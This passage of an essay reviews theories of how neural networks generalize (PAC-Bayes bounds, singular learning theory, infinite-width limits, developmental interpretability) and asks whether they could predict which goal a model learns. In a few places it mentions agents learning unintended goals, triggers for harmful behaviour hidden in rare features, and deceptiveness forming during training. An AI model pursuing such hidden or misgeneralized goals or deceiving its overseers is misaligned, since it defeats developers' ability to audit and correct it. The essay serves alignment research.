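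The result still allows measures that work on photographs or English text, but such measures have to rely on some assumption about the data. Andriushchenko and colleagues studied a very simple network that amounts to a linear formula. One version of sharpness predicts its test error when only a few inputs matter, and a different version is more suitable when they all do. Even the version suited to the data reached a tau of only about 0.8.

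### Compression bounds for language models

Andrew Gordon Wilson is more optimistic. In *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025), he argues that PAC-Bayes and related bounds already account for how very large networks generalize, and that simpler models show the same behavior. He sees no problem with a model that could fit random labels, as long as it is biased toward simpler solutions.

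The argument is clearest with a prior that halves a network's probability for every extra bit in its description. The divergence in the PAC-Bayes bound is then about 0.69 times the description's length in bits. Guaranteeing a gap of at most 22 points on CIFAR-10 would require describing the trained network in only about 900 bytes. Writing down 50,000 random labels from ten categories takes about 166,000 bits, so a network that reproduces them will almost certainly need a description at least that long, which makes its bound vacuous. A network that learned real regularities could have a much shorter description. Description length, unlike capacity, can therefore be lower for Zhang and colleagues' network trained on the true labels than for the one trained on random labels.

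Theorists have made progress with this idea. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep Neural Networks without any modification* (2025) traces it from a first non-vacuous result by Dziugaite and Roy in 2017. By 2022 Lotfi and colleagues could bound the ImageNet error of the MobileViT network at 40.9 percent, and in 2024 they obtained non-vacuous bounds for language models as large as LLaMA 2. The bound tightens as the training set grows, which helps with language models because they train on billions or trillions of words.

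A standing objection is that these bounds hold for a compressed copy of the model, not the one people use. Wilson replies that the compressed models are often practical, and that one can calculate an informative bound from just the size of a trained model's stored file.

*Requential Coding* (2026) gets shorter descriptions by using training data that the model generates. With the data held at 2 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), its bounds improve as models get larger, in step with the true test loss. Bounds based on rounding the weights, the previous best method, work well only for small models trained on a lot of data. The result is notable because for decades theory had suggested that larger models should generalize worse. The bounds are less useful as forecasts, because a model that sees each token only once is always working on new text, and its developers can already read its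 performance on similar text off the training curve.

Others have applied the method to later stages of training. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) covers training in which a program checks the model's answers, as with mathematics problems. The complexity term in the bound then measures only the length of a description of the change from the pre-trained model. *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges* (2026) applies similar bounds to language models that grade other models' outputs.

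### Why a perfect measure would not be enough

Even a measure that predicted the generalization gap perfectly could not distinguish a coin-seeking CoinRun agent from one that moves right. The same problem arises when nobody builds in the ambiguity on purpose. In one experiment, researchers fine-tuned the language model BERT 100 times to judge whether one sentence follows from another, changing only the random seed. All 100 models did about equally well on ordinary test sentences, but their accuracy ranged from 5 to 55 percent on one category of sentences designed to expose shortcuts, such as relying on shared words. Andriushchenko and colleagues later studied 50 of these models and found that sharpness did not help distinguish them, with correlations no higher than 0.04.

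PAC-Bayes bounds don't fill this gap, because they assume that new data come from the same distribution as the training data, and moving the coin breaks that assumption. The bounds also hold no matter how the researcher arrived at the network. This makes them trustworthy as guarantees, but they can't be used to predict which network training will produce, and inner alignment depends on that. Most of these measures also require a finished network, and by then a developer with some held-out data can measure the error directly.

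A simplicity preference may be more useful than the bounds built on it, because it could help researchers rank the goals a model might learn before they train it. This would require a measure of simplicity that matches what gradient descent favors. One candidate is the local learning coefficient from singular learning theory.

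## Singular learning theory

The mathematician Sumio Watanabe developed singular learning theory (SLT) with his students and collaborators over about two decades. It describes Bayesian learning, in which a learner starts with a probability for every possible parameter setting and revises those probabilities as data come in. Classical statistics also covers Bayesian learning, but its main theorems assume that changing a model's parameters always changes its predictions. Neural networks violate this assumption, and SLT doesn't need it.

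### Degeneracy

A parameter setting is degenerate if the parameters can move in some direction without changing the network's function. The rescaling trick from the sharpness debate is one such move, but it works at every setting, so it can't distinguish one solution from another.

Other kinds of degeneracy exist only at certain parameter settings. If all the outgoing weights of a hidden unit are zero, its incoming weights can take any value. A network that solves its task with half its units therefore has much more of this freedom than one that needs every unit. In *Singular Learning Theory with Daniel Murfet* (2024), Murfet explained to Daniel Filan that SLT is mainly about how different solutions come to have different degeneracies, and why a Bayesian learner might prefer the more degenerate ones.

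### The local learning coefficient

The local learning coefficient (LLC), written λ, measures degeneracy by volume. Start at a solution and collect all nearby parameter settings whose loss is higher by less than some small tolerance ε. As ε shrinks, the volume V of this set shrinks too, and λ is the power that describes how fast:

V(ε) ≈ c · ε^λ

(Sometimes there is an extra logarithmic factor, which matters less.) Three simple loss functions show how this works.

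- **L = w².** The loss is below ε when w is between −√ε and √ε. This interval has length 2ε^(1/2), so λ = 1/2.
- **L = w⁴.** Now w can go from −ε^(1/4) to ε^(1/4). The length is 2ε^(1/4), so λ = 1/4. The bottom of this valley is flatter, and the volume shrinks more slowly.
- **L = (u + v)².** There are two parameters, but only their sum affects the loss. The good settings form a diagonal strip whose width is proportional to √ε and whose length doesn't depend on ε. The area shrinks like ε^(1/2), so λ = 1/2, as if there were only one parameter.

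A loss that is a sum of d separate squares has λ = d/2, so 2λ is a sort of effective parameter count. In Murfet's example, a model has ten parameters but its loss uses only eight squares, so λ = 4. Wang and Murfet also define λ in terms of information, as the number of extra bits needed to specify a parameter setting with half the excess loss.

The LLC differs from sharpness. The valley of 100w² is much steeper than that of w², but the interval where 100w² is below ε, which is 0.2√ε long, also shrinks in proportion to √ε, so both have λ = 1/2. The LLC also stays the same under any smooth change of coordinates, so the rescaling that undermined the older sharpness measures does not affect it.

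### Accuracy against complexity

After n examples, a Bayesian learner weights each parameter setting by its prior probability times e^(−nL), where L is the average loss per example. To compare two solutions, we add up the weight in the region around each one. Settings whose loss is more than about 1/n above the region's minimum contribute little. The total is therefore roughly e^(−nL), with L now the loss at the minimum, times the volume at tolerance 1/n, which is proportional to n^(−λ). The negative logarithm of this total is the region's free energy:

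F ≈ nL + λ ln n

The region with the lower free energy gets more of the probability. The first term of the free energy penalizes inaccuracy and grows in proportion to n, the number of data points. The second penalizes complexity and grows much more slowly. A simple but slightly inaccurate solution can therefore be more probable than a complex but accurate one when data are scarce, and less probable once there are enough data.

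Suppose a complex solution's loss is 0.01 lower than a simple one's, and its λ is 10 higher. If we ignore the smaller terms, the complex solution has the lower free energy once 0.01n exceeds 10 ln n.

| Examples (n) | Gain from accuracy (0.01n) | Cost of complexity (10 ln n) | Odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10 | 69 | Overwhelmingly for the simple solution |
| 8,000 | 80 | 90 | About 19,000 to 1 for the simple solution |
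| 9,100 | 91 | 91 | Roughly even |
| 10,000 | 100 | 92 | About 2,700 to 1 for the complex solution |
| 20,000 | 200 | 99 | Overwhelmingly for the complex solution |

The learner switches abruptly near n = 9,100, which SLT researchers call a phase transition, by analogy with water freezing. The exact point depends on the terms we ignored. If those terms added 10 to the complex solution's free energy, the switch would come near n = 10,200.

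If two solutions have the same loss, the theory predicts the one with the lower λ, and more strongly as the amount of data grows. This is why people working on inner alignment are interested in it. "Get the coin" and "move right" earned the same reward in CoinRun, so if the theory applies to such agents, we could use the λ of each solution to predict which one they would learn. Wang and Murfet suggest that the theory may also explain why the maze agent kept going to the corner when the cheese was near the corner but not in it. They cite a 2026 extension of SLT to reinforcement learning, in which a Bayesian learner can favor a simpler policy even though it earns less reward.

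The same coefficient governs generalization in distribution. For a Bayesian learner with a large number n of training examples, the expected excess loss on new examples is about λ/n. In a classical model, λ is half the number of parameters, so a model with more parameters than examples would be expected to generalize poorly. In a degenerate network, λ can be much smaller than half the number of parameters.

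### Estimating the coefficient

Calculating λ exactly requires a technique from algebraic geometry called resolution of singularities, which is intractable for most networks. Researchers usually estimate it instead, with a method that Lau and colleagues introduced. A program starts at the trained parameters and takes a long series of small random steps. Each step combines a move that tends to lower the loss, some random noise, and a pull back toward the starting point. The estimate is

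λ̂ = nβ × (average loss during the walk − loss at the start)

where β controls how strongly the loss restrains the noise. This works because, when volume grows like ε^λ, the average excess loss in such a walk is λ/(nβ). If most random steps from a solution raise the loss, the estimate comes out high.

Hitchcock and Hoogland (2025), in *From Global to Local*, point out that nobody has proved that these walks sample the right distribution in a degenerate landscape. The existing proofs assume that the gradient doesn't grow too quickly as the parameters move away from a minimum. This assumption fails even for deep linear networks, which only multiply matrices together. When it fails, the basic version of the sampler can diverge. The pull toward the starting point also departs from the theory, which assumes a region with a definite boundary. Researchers have to choose the pull's strength, along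 with β and the step size. In their bracket experiment, Wang and Murfet found that larger steps made the sampling unstable, so they used very small ones and 5,000 draws per walk.

Deep linear networks are a useful test because their learning coefficients are known exactly. Hitchcock and Hoogland compared five samplers on such networks, with up to about 100 million parameters, and found that the best ones recovered information about the local geometry. They regard explaining this success as an open theoretical problem. The result is reassuring, but linear networks are very different from language models, for which there is no exact answer to check against.

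### Susceptibilities

The LLC describes a whole solution and doesn't show which data made it simple or complex. Susceptibilities address this. In physics, a susceptibility is how much a material's magnetization changes in response to a weak magnetic field. In SLT, the Bayesian learner's distribution over parameters plays the role of the material, and a small change to the training data plays the role of the field. The susceptibility is the rate at which an average over that distribution changes as the data change.

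The average usually concerns one component of a network, such as an attention head, a part of a language model that moves information between positions in the text. Researchers freeze everything else and let the component's weights wander near their trained values. They then record how the overall loss varies together with the loss on one particular token in its context. From this covariance they can calculate how giving that token more weight would affect the component, without retraining anything. (A related tool, the Bayesian influence function, targets a model's predictions instead of its internal parts.)

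Repeating this for many components and tokens gives a table of numbers, the matrix χ. For a small change in the data, dh, it predicts the change in the network's internal averages:

dμ = χ dh

If we know what internal change we want, we can try to solve this equation for dh. This is the idea behind Wang and Murfet's *Patterning*.

### Changing which algorithm a network learns

Wang and Murfet first tried to control the induction circuit in a model with two layers of eight attention heads each. One pattern in the model's susceptibility matrix linked this circuit to repeated phrases in the training text. They gave the tokens most strongly associated with the pattern a weight of 0, 1, 2 or 4 and trained four models at each setting.

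With a weight of 0, the circuit almost entirely failed to form. Higher weights made it form earlier, and models trained with a weight of 4 often had three induction heads, where ordinary models typically had one. The ordinary weighting gave the lowest loss on normal text. The changes in the circuit confirm that susceptibilities can be used to find the relevant data, but the test was not very demanding, because anyone who knew what induction heads do could have guessed that removing repetition would suppress them.

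The second experiment is closer to inner alignment. Small transformers were trained to judge whether a string of up to 40 brackets was correctly nested. The training data left out every string that had equal numbers of opening and closing brackets but wasn't correctly nested, such as "))((". Two rules fit this data perfectly: "Nested", which checks the order, and "Equal-Count", which only counts. Testing a network on the excluded strings shows which rule it learned, because Nested rejects them all and Equal-Count accepts them all.

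Wang and Murfet took three networks that had learned each rule and measured how 1,024 training strings affected λ in both groups. They looked for strings that made one rule more complex relative to the other, and found two recognizable types:

- "Almost nested" strings would be correct except for two extra closing brackets at the end. These should make Nested more complex.
- "Almost equal" strings have two brackets too many of one kind, and spend most of their length with more closing than opening brackets. These should make Equal-Count more complex.

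Both rules reject both types, so the new examples were consistent with both rules. Wang and Murfet replaced other incorrect strings with large numbers of these examples, then trained 100 networks on each dataset.

| Training data | Effect on the estimated λ | Mean accuracy on excluded strings |
|---|---|---|
| Original | (baseline) | 0.310 |
| More "almost nested" strings | Rises for Nested, hardly changes for Equal-Count | 0.004 |
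| More "almost equal" strings | Falls for both, and much more for Nested | 0.497 |

The first change worked as planned, and all 100 networks learned Equal-Count. The strings added in the second change were meant to make Equal-Count more complex. They moved training toward Nested, but by making Nested simpler. Wang and Murfet suggest that the change may have been too large for an equation that strictly holds only for tiny changes. The λ values measured on the new data still matched the direction in which training moved, which supports the link between λ and training. The susceptibilities were less successful, since they identified useful strings but predicted the wrong mechanism.

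Wang and Murfet could eliminate the rule a developer would want but couldn't reliably produce it. They attribute this difference to "almost nested" strings being rare in the original data, so adding some has a larger effect.

A bigger limitation is that they needed fully trained networks of both kinds before they could measure anything, and they used the excluded strings to tell the two apart. A developer with access to those strings could add them to the training data instead, as Langosco and colleagues did by moving the coin. The method would be most useful for an unwanted goal that no available test reveals, but in that case there would be no labeled examples to start from. Even so, they found that examples on which two rules agree can determine which rule a network learns, which is slightly surprising.

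The amount of computation required is another obstacle. Calculating the susceptibilities for the induction experiment took about 500 times as much computation as training the model. Wang and Murfet expect this ratio to fall for larger models, because the computation needed for training grows faster with model size than the computation needed to measure one checkpoint. They also say that the connection between their measurements and safety-relevant behavior still needs work.

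### Does a low coefficient mean a simple function?

Joar Skalse's *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory* (2023) argues that SLT doesn't explain why neural networks generalize. The theory predicts a bias toward regions with a low λ, but that helps only if those regions contain functions that are simple in the ordinary sense, which the theory doesn't guarantee.

Skalse's example is a 15-parameter model that learns polynomials up to degree four and has many redundant ways to write the higher-degree terms. He claims that, given a single data point, the solution with the lowest λ is a needlessly complicated polynomial. SLT's theorems apply to this model, but we'd expect it to generalize badly from little data. One respondent doubted the ranking in the original version of the example, but agreed that someone could build a model with this property.

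Skalse thinks the important thing is the parameter–function map, which specifies the function each parameter setting produces. He thinks this map is heavily biased toward simple functions in neural networks, so random parameters are exponentially more likely to produce a function with a short description. If training resembles picking at random among the settings that fit the data, this bias would explain generalization without SLT.

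Murfet replied that λ measures how hard it is to refine an almost correct parameter setting within a given model, and was never meant to measure a function's complexity in the abstract. He thinks SLT comes close to explaining how models with more parameters than data can generalize at all, apart from some gaps such as whether its large-data limit is appropriate. But he conceded that SLT is "far from resolving" why neural networks, out of all such models, generalize well on real data, because an answer would have to include specific facts about neural networks and natural data. Skalse said this was exactly his criticism.

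Skalse and Murfet agreed on more than the title of the post suggests. Skalse thinks λ almost certainly correlates with simplicity in neural networks, and that SLT could help explain sudden changes during training. Murfet said at the time that he saw the theory's value in explaining those changes rather than the generalization puzzle.

Skalse's objection matters somewhat less for predicting goals than for explaining generalization. If networks favor low-λ solutions, then λ is the right thing to calculate, whether or not those solutions look simple to us. But researchers currently estimate λ at parameter settings they already have. To rank "get the coin" against "move right" before training, they would need either a setting that implements each goal or a way to calculate λ from a description of the goal, and SLT provides neither.

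### Finite data and real training

Dmitry Vaintrob raises a different objection in *SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning*. Singular learning theory fixes the number of parameters and lets the amount of data go to infinity. Real networks have enormous numbers of parameters, and in the worst case the theory's formulas may become accurate only when the amount of data is exponential in some power of that number.

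The formulas also require degeneracies to be exact. Suppose the true loss is w⁴ + 0.001w². When w is very close to zero, the second term dominates, so λ is 1/2. But at any tolerance much above a millionth, the loss is approximately w⁴, and a learner would behave as if λ were 1/4 until it had seen hundreds of thousands of examples. So the true λ can be a poor guide to how a learner behaves with realistic amounts of data.

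Vaintrob gives the example of approximating one of a network's weight matrices by a product of two smaller ones. SLT makes a distinctive prediction when part of the matrix is exactly zero. In real networks the corresponding values decrease gradually, and he reports that treating the small ones as zero mispredicts even how the free energy grows with data. He leaves out much of the mathematics, so this is hard to check from the post alone. He also cites a study of modular addition (adding numbers on a clock face) in which the free energy depends mainly on the network's many dimensions acting together rather than on any one degenerate point.

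He still admires several of the experiments, and thinks λ̂ and susceptibilities measure something real about learning whether or not SLT's limit applies. On this view, the estimates could help predict what a network learns, but SLT's theorems wouldn't be the reason to trust them.

The theory's phase transitions happen as a Bayesian learner sees more data, whereas gradient descent moves a network step by step through parameter settings. Murfet told Filan that applying the theory's prediction to gradient descent isn't rigorously justified and has to be tested, and he pointed to stages in the training of a small language model as early support. Skalse, despite his other criticisms, isn't worried about this gap, because he thinks gradient descent behaves much like Bayesian sampling in practice. A commenter on his post disagreed, noting that networks trained on modular addition sometimes memorize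 even when a general solution is available. Wang and Murfet call the correspondence a hypothesis and count their own retraining results as further evidence for it.

### Grokking and exact coefficients

Modular addition is a popular test because it often produces grokking, in which a network fits its training examples early, does badly on new ones for a long time, and then improves quite suddenly. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (Cullen, Estan-Ruiz and colleagues, 2026) proposes that the network moves from a memorizing solution with a high λ to a general one with a lower λ.

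They trained a two-layer network from 100 random starting points and estimated λ from the training data alone. The estimate rose to a peak and then fell as accuracy on new examples improved, even though training accuracy was already near its maximum. That fits their account. However, a standard measure of curvature followed almost the same path during the transition, so λ wasn't needed to detect it. The two measures diverged only afterward, when λ kept falling and curvature started to rise.

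Cullen and colleagues also derived formulas for λ in these networks, which square the input to each hidden unit. For the general solution with K hidden units and addition modulo p, λ = K(3p − 1)/2. Their experiments confirmed that λ grows in proportion to K and roughly in proportion to p. Wider networks therefore had a higher λ even though they all generalized, so λ can't be used in any simple way to compare networks of different sizes.

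The formulas don't establish that memorizing has the higher λ, either. They give the memorizing solution a λ of at most pK/2, which is always lower than the value for the general solution. But the comparison is unfair because the memorizing formula treats the first layer as frozen and so leaves out most of the parameters. The evidence for the proposed order comes from the measured curves. Cullen and colleagues add that their analysis concerns which solution a Bayesian learner would prefer, not when gradient descent will move to it.

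Exact values of λ are known for few nonlinear networks. *Upper Bounds for Local Learning Coefficients of Three-Layer Neural Networks* (Kurumadani, 2026) derives upper bounds on λ for networks with one hidden layer and a broad class of smooth activation functions. The bound matches previously known exact values for networks with a single input, but it is sometimes too high for networks with two or more. Researchers can use these bounds to check their estimates of λ, since a reliable estimate shouldn't exceed them. The bounds are less useful for predicting which of two solutions training will favor, because the solution with the higher bound may still have the lower λ.

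## Coarse laws of training and mechanistic detail

The local learning coefficient reduces a solution with thousands or millions of parameters to a single number, much as physicists describe a gas by its pressure and temperature and ignore the individual molecules. Many researchers outside singular learning theory also look for coarse laws of training, and some of the laws they have found are accurate. But these laws will help us predict a network's goals only if goals depend on averages, as pressure does. If a goal depends on fine details of a particular network, predicting it will require finding those details.

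Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, make an ambitious case for the coarse approach. They call the theory they expect "learning mechanics", by analogy with branches of physics such as statistical mechanics, and cite five kinds of evidence that it is emerging:

1. Exact solutions for simplified networks.
2. Simpler behavior in the limit of infinite width or depth.
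3. Empirical laws about averages, such as scaling laws, which relate a model's loss to its size, data and compute.
4. Methods for separating the effects of hyperparameters, the settings (such as the learning rate) that a developer chooses before training.
5. Behavior that different architectures and datasets have in common.

One coarse law comes from deep linear networks, which, under suitable starting conditions, learn the strongest statistical links between inputs and outputs first and the weaker ones later. Ordinary networks also often learn simple functions first. A law like this might help researchers rank the goals a network could learn, because a rule that forms early may get most of the reward before other rules develop. But the strength of a link has an exact mathematical definition in linear networks, and nobody has an equivalent definition for a goal such as "get the coin".

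### Infinitely wide networks

A network's width is the number of units in each hidden layer. Theorists study infinite width because individual fluctuations average out, which makes the mathematics simpler. Physicists derive the gas law for infinitely many molecules for the same reason.

The result depends on how we scale the network's output. In a network with one hidden layer of N units, the output is the sum of the units' contributions multiplied by a small factor. If the factor is 1/√N, each unit's weights need to shift by only about 1/√N to change the output substantially, because the N small effects add up. With 10,000 units, that is about a hundredth of a typical weight. If the factor is 1/N, the same change in output requires shifts about as large as the weights themselves, however wide the network is.

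With the 1/√N factor, the weights of a very wide network move so little that its output is almost exactly linear in its parameters:

f(x; θ) ≈ f(x; θ₀) + ∇f(x; θ₀) · (θ − θ₀)

Here θ₀ is the starting point, and ∇f(x; θ₀) lists how strongly each parameter affects the output on input x. Training then amounts to linear regression with fixed features. The neural tangent kernel (NTK) measures how much two inputs have in common under those features:

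K(x, x′) = ∇f(x; θ₀) · ∇f(x′; θ₀)

When gradient descent corrects the output on a training example x′, the output on a new input x changes in proportion to K(x, x′). Theorists can therefore calculate from the architecture, before any training, how training on one input will affect the output on another, which is very close to what a science of generalization is meant to provide.

In most networks, the internal features change during training. The NTK limit leaves this out, so it often overestimates how much data a network needs. The 1/N factor gives the mean-field limit, in which features do change. Theorists then track the distribution of all the hidden units instead of following each one, and this distribution evolves deterministically.

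Researchers call the fixed-feature regime "lazy" and the other one "rich". Networks of ordinary size show the same contrast. Simon and colleagues reproduce an experiment in which a network with 200 hidden units learns to imitate a network with three. When they multiply the output by a small number, the weights grow and cluster around the three directions that the smaller network uses. With a large number, the loss still falls, but the weights hardly move. So one coarse setting can determine whether a network forms new features.

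It may even help determine which algorithm the network learns. In a comment on Lawrence Chan's post *The paper that killed deep learning theory*, Dmitry Vaintrob reports that mean-field theory recovers the algorithm that lets networks generalize on modular addition, but the NTK does not. Some of the work he describes is unpublished, so his report is hard to check.

The NTK may still be relevant to alignment, because Simon and colleagues cite evidence that fine-tuning a language model is nearly linear. If it is, a developer could use the pre-trained model's gradients to estimate how a fine-tuning example will affect the model's answer to another prompt. The formula would be general, but the gradients depend on what that particular model has already learned.

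### Laws about the learning rate

The learning rate, η, controls how far the parameters move at each step of gradient descent. Suppose the loss along one direction is ½sw², where w is the signed distance from the minimum and s is the curvature. Each step multiplies w by 1 − ηs. If η is 0.02 and s is 90, the multiplier is −0.8, so w changes sign at each step but shrinks in size. If s is 110, the multiplier is −1.2, so w still changes sign but grows in size. The boundary between shrinking and growing is s = 2/η, which is 100 here.

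When researchers train a typical network using the whole dataset at every step, its sharpness (the greatest curvature of the loss in any direction) rises to about 2/η, where η is the learning rate, and then stays close to that value. This regime is called the edge of stability. Training doesn't diverge, because the loss isn't exactly quadratic and the growing oscillations push the parameters toward flatter regions. Theorists can now model these runs quite accurately as smooth descent with an added penalty on curvature. They still can't explain quantitatively why sharpness rises in realistic networks.

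This law may partly explain why sharpness tracked the learning rate when Andriushchenko and colleagues tested whether sharpness predicts generalization. The law probably can't help us tell which rule a network has learned. If we trained bracket-matching networks this way, we would expect those that learned Nested and those that learned Equal-Count to reach about the same sharpness.

The clearest practical result of the width limits is maximal-update parameterization, or µP. With standard settings, the best learning rate falls as a transformer gets wider, so a value tuned on a small model is wrong for a large one. Greg Yang and his collaborators wrote the learning rate as

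η = η₀ · width^c

and worked out which exponents let features keep changing at infinite width without making training unstable. They did the same for other hyperparameters, such as the size of the starting weights. With µP, the best η₀ is nearly constant across widths, so a developer can find it on a cheap narrow model and reuse it on an expensive wide one.

With µP, researchers can successfully use small models to predict which hyperparameters will train large models well, but the theory doesn't fully explain why this works. It describes what happens at infinite width, and µP is useful only because the best hyperparameters stabilize at much smaller widths. The prediction also covers only hyperparameters, and the theory gives no reason to expect a small model's honesty to carry over in the same way.

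### How much the coarse theory can explain

Simon and colleagues prefer accurate predictions of average behavior to rigorous bounds on the worst case. They divide the study of neural networks into three levels. Learning mechanics is the physics, mechanistic interpretability (reverse-engineering the algorithms inside trained networks) is the biology, and the study of a model's personality and goals is the psychology. They concede that learning mechanics is "too low-level to answer important questions of semantic meaning on its own". As an illustration, they suggest trying to write a formula that distinguishes dogs from cats using the brightness of each pixel. It would presumably be even harder to write a formula that identifies when a model is deceiving its user.

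They hope that the levels will support one another. For example, interpretability researchers often assume that a meaningful feature corresponds to a direction in the network's internal activity, and a theory of training might establish when this is true. That would help only indirectly with predicting goals.

Chan, an alignment researcher, doubts that the theory will be as broad or as useful as its supporters hope. In *Quick Paper Review* (2026) he argues that the field has mostly explained results that people already knew. He makes an exception for methods like µP, but says that experiments or a simple toy model can also lead to them. He adds that learning mechanics offers no hope of understanding the algorithm inside any particular network, let alone a rigorous tool for auditing one.

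The two sides disagree about how much practitioners use the theory. Chan says engineers told him it hasn't been useful for large language models. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026), a summary from Imbue, where Simon works, says developers now use µP in production-scale training. Neither gives enough detail to settle the matter.

Days later Chan partly retracted his criticism in *Maybe I was too harsh on deep learning theory (three days ago)*. After reading more of the work behind µP, he credited it with building on its own results and making predictions that held up in practice. He still thought that a theory of which features a network learns was far from established, and that µP by itself was not relevant to safety. His objection about auditing also stands, and it matters more for inner alignment because a developer has to decide whether to release one particular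 model and can't do so from a law about typical models.

In a comment, Vaintrob defended partial theories by comparing them to early twentieth-century physics, in which incomplete tools eventually combined to explain the Sun. Chan replied that by the 1930s physicists already knew what the Sun was made of and had a good idea of where its energy came from, whereas nobody has a comparable account of how gradient descent produces capable systems. Chan still favors much more investment in theory.

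A commenter on Chan's review suggests instead that if a sophisticated theory of the learning process explains so little about language models, perhaps most of what needs explaining is in the data. Writing Ruby code is obviously more like writing Python code than like designing a jet turbine. But we have no principled way to calculate this from the tasks' loss functions, so we can't calculate how far training on one should carry over to another. Developers face the same problem in predicting a model's dispositions, because they need to know which new situations it will treat as similar to its training examples.

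Chan replied that generalization must also depend on the learner, since a rock learns nothing from any dataset, and asked why a theory of data should be more useful than a theory of the learner. Simon and colleagues think both are necessary. This seems right, since different data changed what the CoinRun agents learned, but the maze agent's preference for color came from something other than the data.

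### Renormalization

Some physicists and alignment researchers want a coarse theory that would apply to individual networks. They borrow from renormalization, the set of methods physicists use to work out which small-scale details affect large-scale behavior.

We can simplify a grid of tiny magnets, each pointing up or down, by replacing every block of nine with one larger magnet that points the way most of them do. We then adjust the strength of the interactions so that the new description still gives the right large-scale measurements. As we repeat this, some features of the interactions grow in importance and others fade. Physicists call the growing ones relevant and the fading ones irrelevant. An effect that halves at each step is about a thousandth of its original size after ten steps, so we can ignore it.

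In *Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability*, Greenspan, Berman and colleagues (2026) propose looking for a similar structure in neural networks. They would sort a network's internal features by their effect on a chosen behavior, then try to prove that those ranked as irrelevant can't change the behavior by more than a small amount ε, a property they call separation of scales. One could also test this empirically by disturbing only those features and checking whether the behavior changes by more than ε.

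Such a bound would limit how much dangerous behavior could hide in a network's fine details. It would also partly provide the auditing tool that Chan finds missing from learning mechanics, because it would describe the particular network being audited instead of a typical one.

It is uncertain whether networks have this structure. Magnets sit at definite distances from each other, which gives physicists a natural way to zoom out. Networks have several possible substitutes for distance, such as the length of text a feature depends on, but none is clearly right. Greenspan and colleagues don't claim that networks are strictly renormalizable. They warn that even a coarse description may need a great many features, and they expect rigorous results first in toy models.

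Choosing which features to ignore is also risky. One candidate for "irrelevant" is a direction in the network's activity that varies little across the data. Such a direction could still change a great deal when a rare phrase appears, and a trigger for harmful behavior would look just like this. The bound would therefore have to hold for unusual inputs, as well as those researchers used to sort the features. An earlier call for research by Greenspan (2025) included the question of whether deception separates from finer features at any scale, but *Opportunity Space* leaves that research program for later.

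### Is a goal a coarse property?

The details of individual neural networks may not matter much if training pushes different systems toward the same result. Simon and colleagues describe image generators with different architectures that produce nearly identical pictures from the same random noise. As language models improve, their internal representations also become more similar to those of vision models, although this apparent convergence depends heavily on how researchers measure similarity. If training does push different systems toward the same result, dispositions might vary along a few directions that many models share, as some fine-tuning experiments on models' "personas" suggest.

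Many theorists also suspect that practical networks are noisy approximations to infinitely large ones. If they're right, chance differences between training runs should matter less as models grow, and their dispositions should become easier to predict from the training recipe.

But two circuits can agree throughout training and still generalize differently, as Nested and Equal-Count did. The 100 BERT models also varied so much on the sentences designed to expose shortcuts that their average would poorly predict any one model's result.

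These cases rule out only coarse theories that rely on loss and accuracy. The local learning coefficient is also a single number, but it changed differently with new data in the two kinds of bracket network. A useful theory of goals would need quantities that reflect such differences, and ideally a way to calculate them before training.

A goal could also be easy to measure but hard to predict. Physicists can predict that iron will become magnetic when it cools below a certain temperature, and how strongly, but without an outside field, tiny disturbances determine which way the magnetization points. That direction is then easy to check with a compass. If goals are like this, developers can't forecast them from the planned recipe alone, but a small push during training might be enough to choose between them, just as a weak magnetic field can align the iron.

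Researchers could test these possibilities by training many models with different seeds and architectures on the same data, then scoring each one on a wide range of dispositions. If a few numbers accounted for most of the variation and predicted the results of new tests on new models, goals would look like coarse properties. If models that matched on those numbers still behaved differently in a new situation, and researchers could reverse the difference by editing one small circuit, the mechanistic details would matter.

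Researchers could test how much the learned rule depends on chance by training bracket-matching networks of increasing width, using the mean-field scaling, which lets features change. Because the mean-field limit is deterministic, we would expect nearly all sufficiently wide networks to learn the same rule from the same data. If some very wide networks still learned Nested while others learned Equal-Count, training would be amplifying small random differences, and a theory based on averages could at best predict the probability of each rule.

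## Watching structure form during training

When developers can't predict which rule a network will learn, they might still see it forming. This is the hope behind developmental interpretability, the study of how structure forms in networks, stage by stage, during training. *Towards Developmental Interpretability* describes an ideal case in which developers detect the change that produces misaligned values or deceptiveness, then prevent it or abort the run. They would need a detection method that flags harmful changes early enough to act on, misses few of them and rarely flags harmless ones. They would also need a way to find out what the new structure does.

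### Induction heads and grokking

Induction heads are a well-studied example of a structure that forms suddenly. They continue repeated patterns. If "Maria Lopez" appears early in a text and "Maria" comes up again, they make "Lopez" more likely. This takes two attention heads in different layers. The first adds to each token a record of the token before it. The second uses those records to find the token that followed the earlier "Maria", and copies it.

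*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage et al., 2022) studied 34 transformers over the course of training. In language models of every size with more than one layer, induction heads formed during a short period early in training, and the loss curve showed a bump. In the same period, the models gained most of their ability to learn from context, measured by how much better they predicted the 500th token of a text than the 50th. An architectural change that shifted when the heads formed also shifted when the models gained this ability. Removing the heads from small models greatly reduced it. For large models, the evidence that the heads produce this ability is mostly correlational.

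Anyone watching the loss could have seen the bump, but not what had formed. Olsson and colleagues could interpret the bump because they had already worked out how induction heads operate in small, fully trained models. Theorists have since made some progress on predicting when the heads will form. Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, found that in a simplified transformer the time until an induction head emerges grows with the square of the input length, so doubling the length should roughly quadruple the time.

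Grokking, the late switch from memorizing to a general rule, also looks sudden if one measures only accuracy. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) reverse-engineered a small transformer that had grokked modular addition. It represented the numbers as waves of a few key frequencies and added them using trigonometric identities. Knowing these frequencies, the researchers could measure memorization and the general algorithm separately at earlier points in training. They removed all the other frequencies to test the general algorithm alone, and removed the key ones to test the network without it. Both measures were changing steadily before accuracy on new examples jumped.

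So the network's internal structure gave a warning that its test accuracy did not. But the researchers needed the finished algorithm to know what to measure. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research for safety, reports that researchers usually derive such measures from the mechanism at the end of training and then apply them to copies of the network saved earlier. A developer could reuse a measure on the next training run if the same mechanism formed again. But the first time a network developed a particular harmful goal, there would be no finished example from which to derive the measure.

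### Five stages in a small language model

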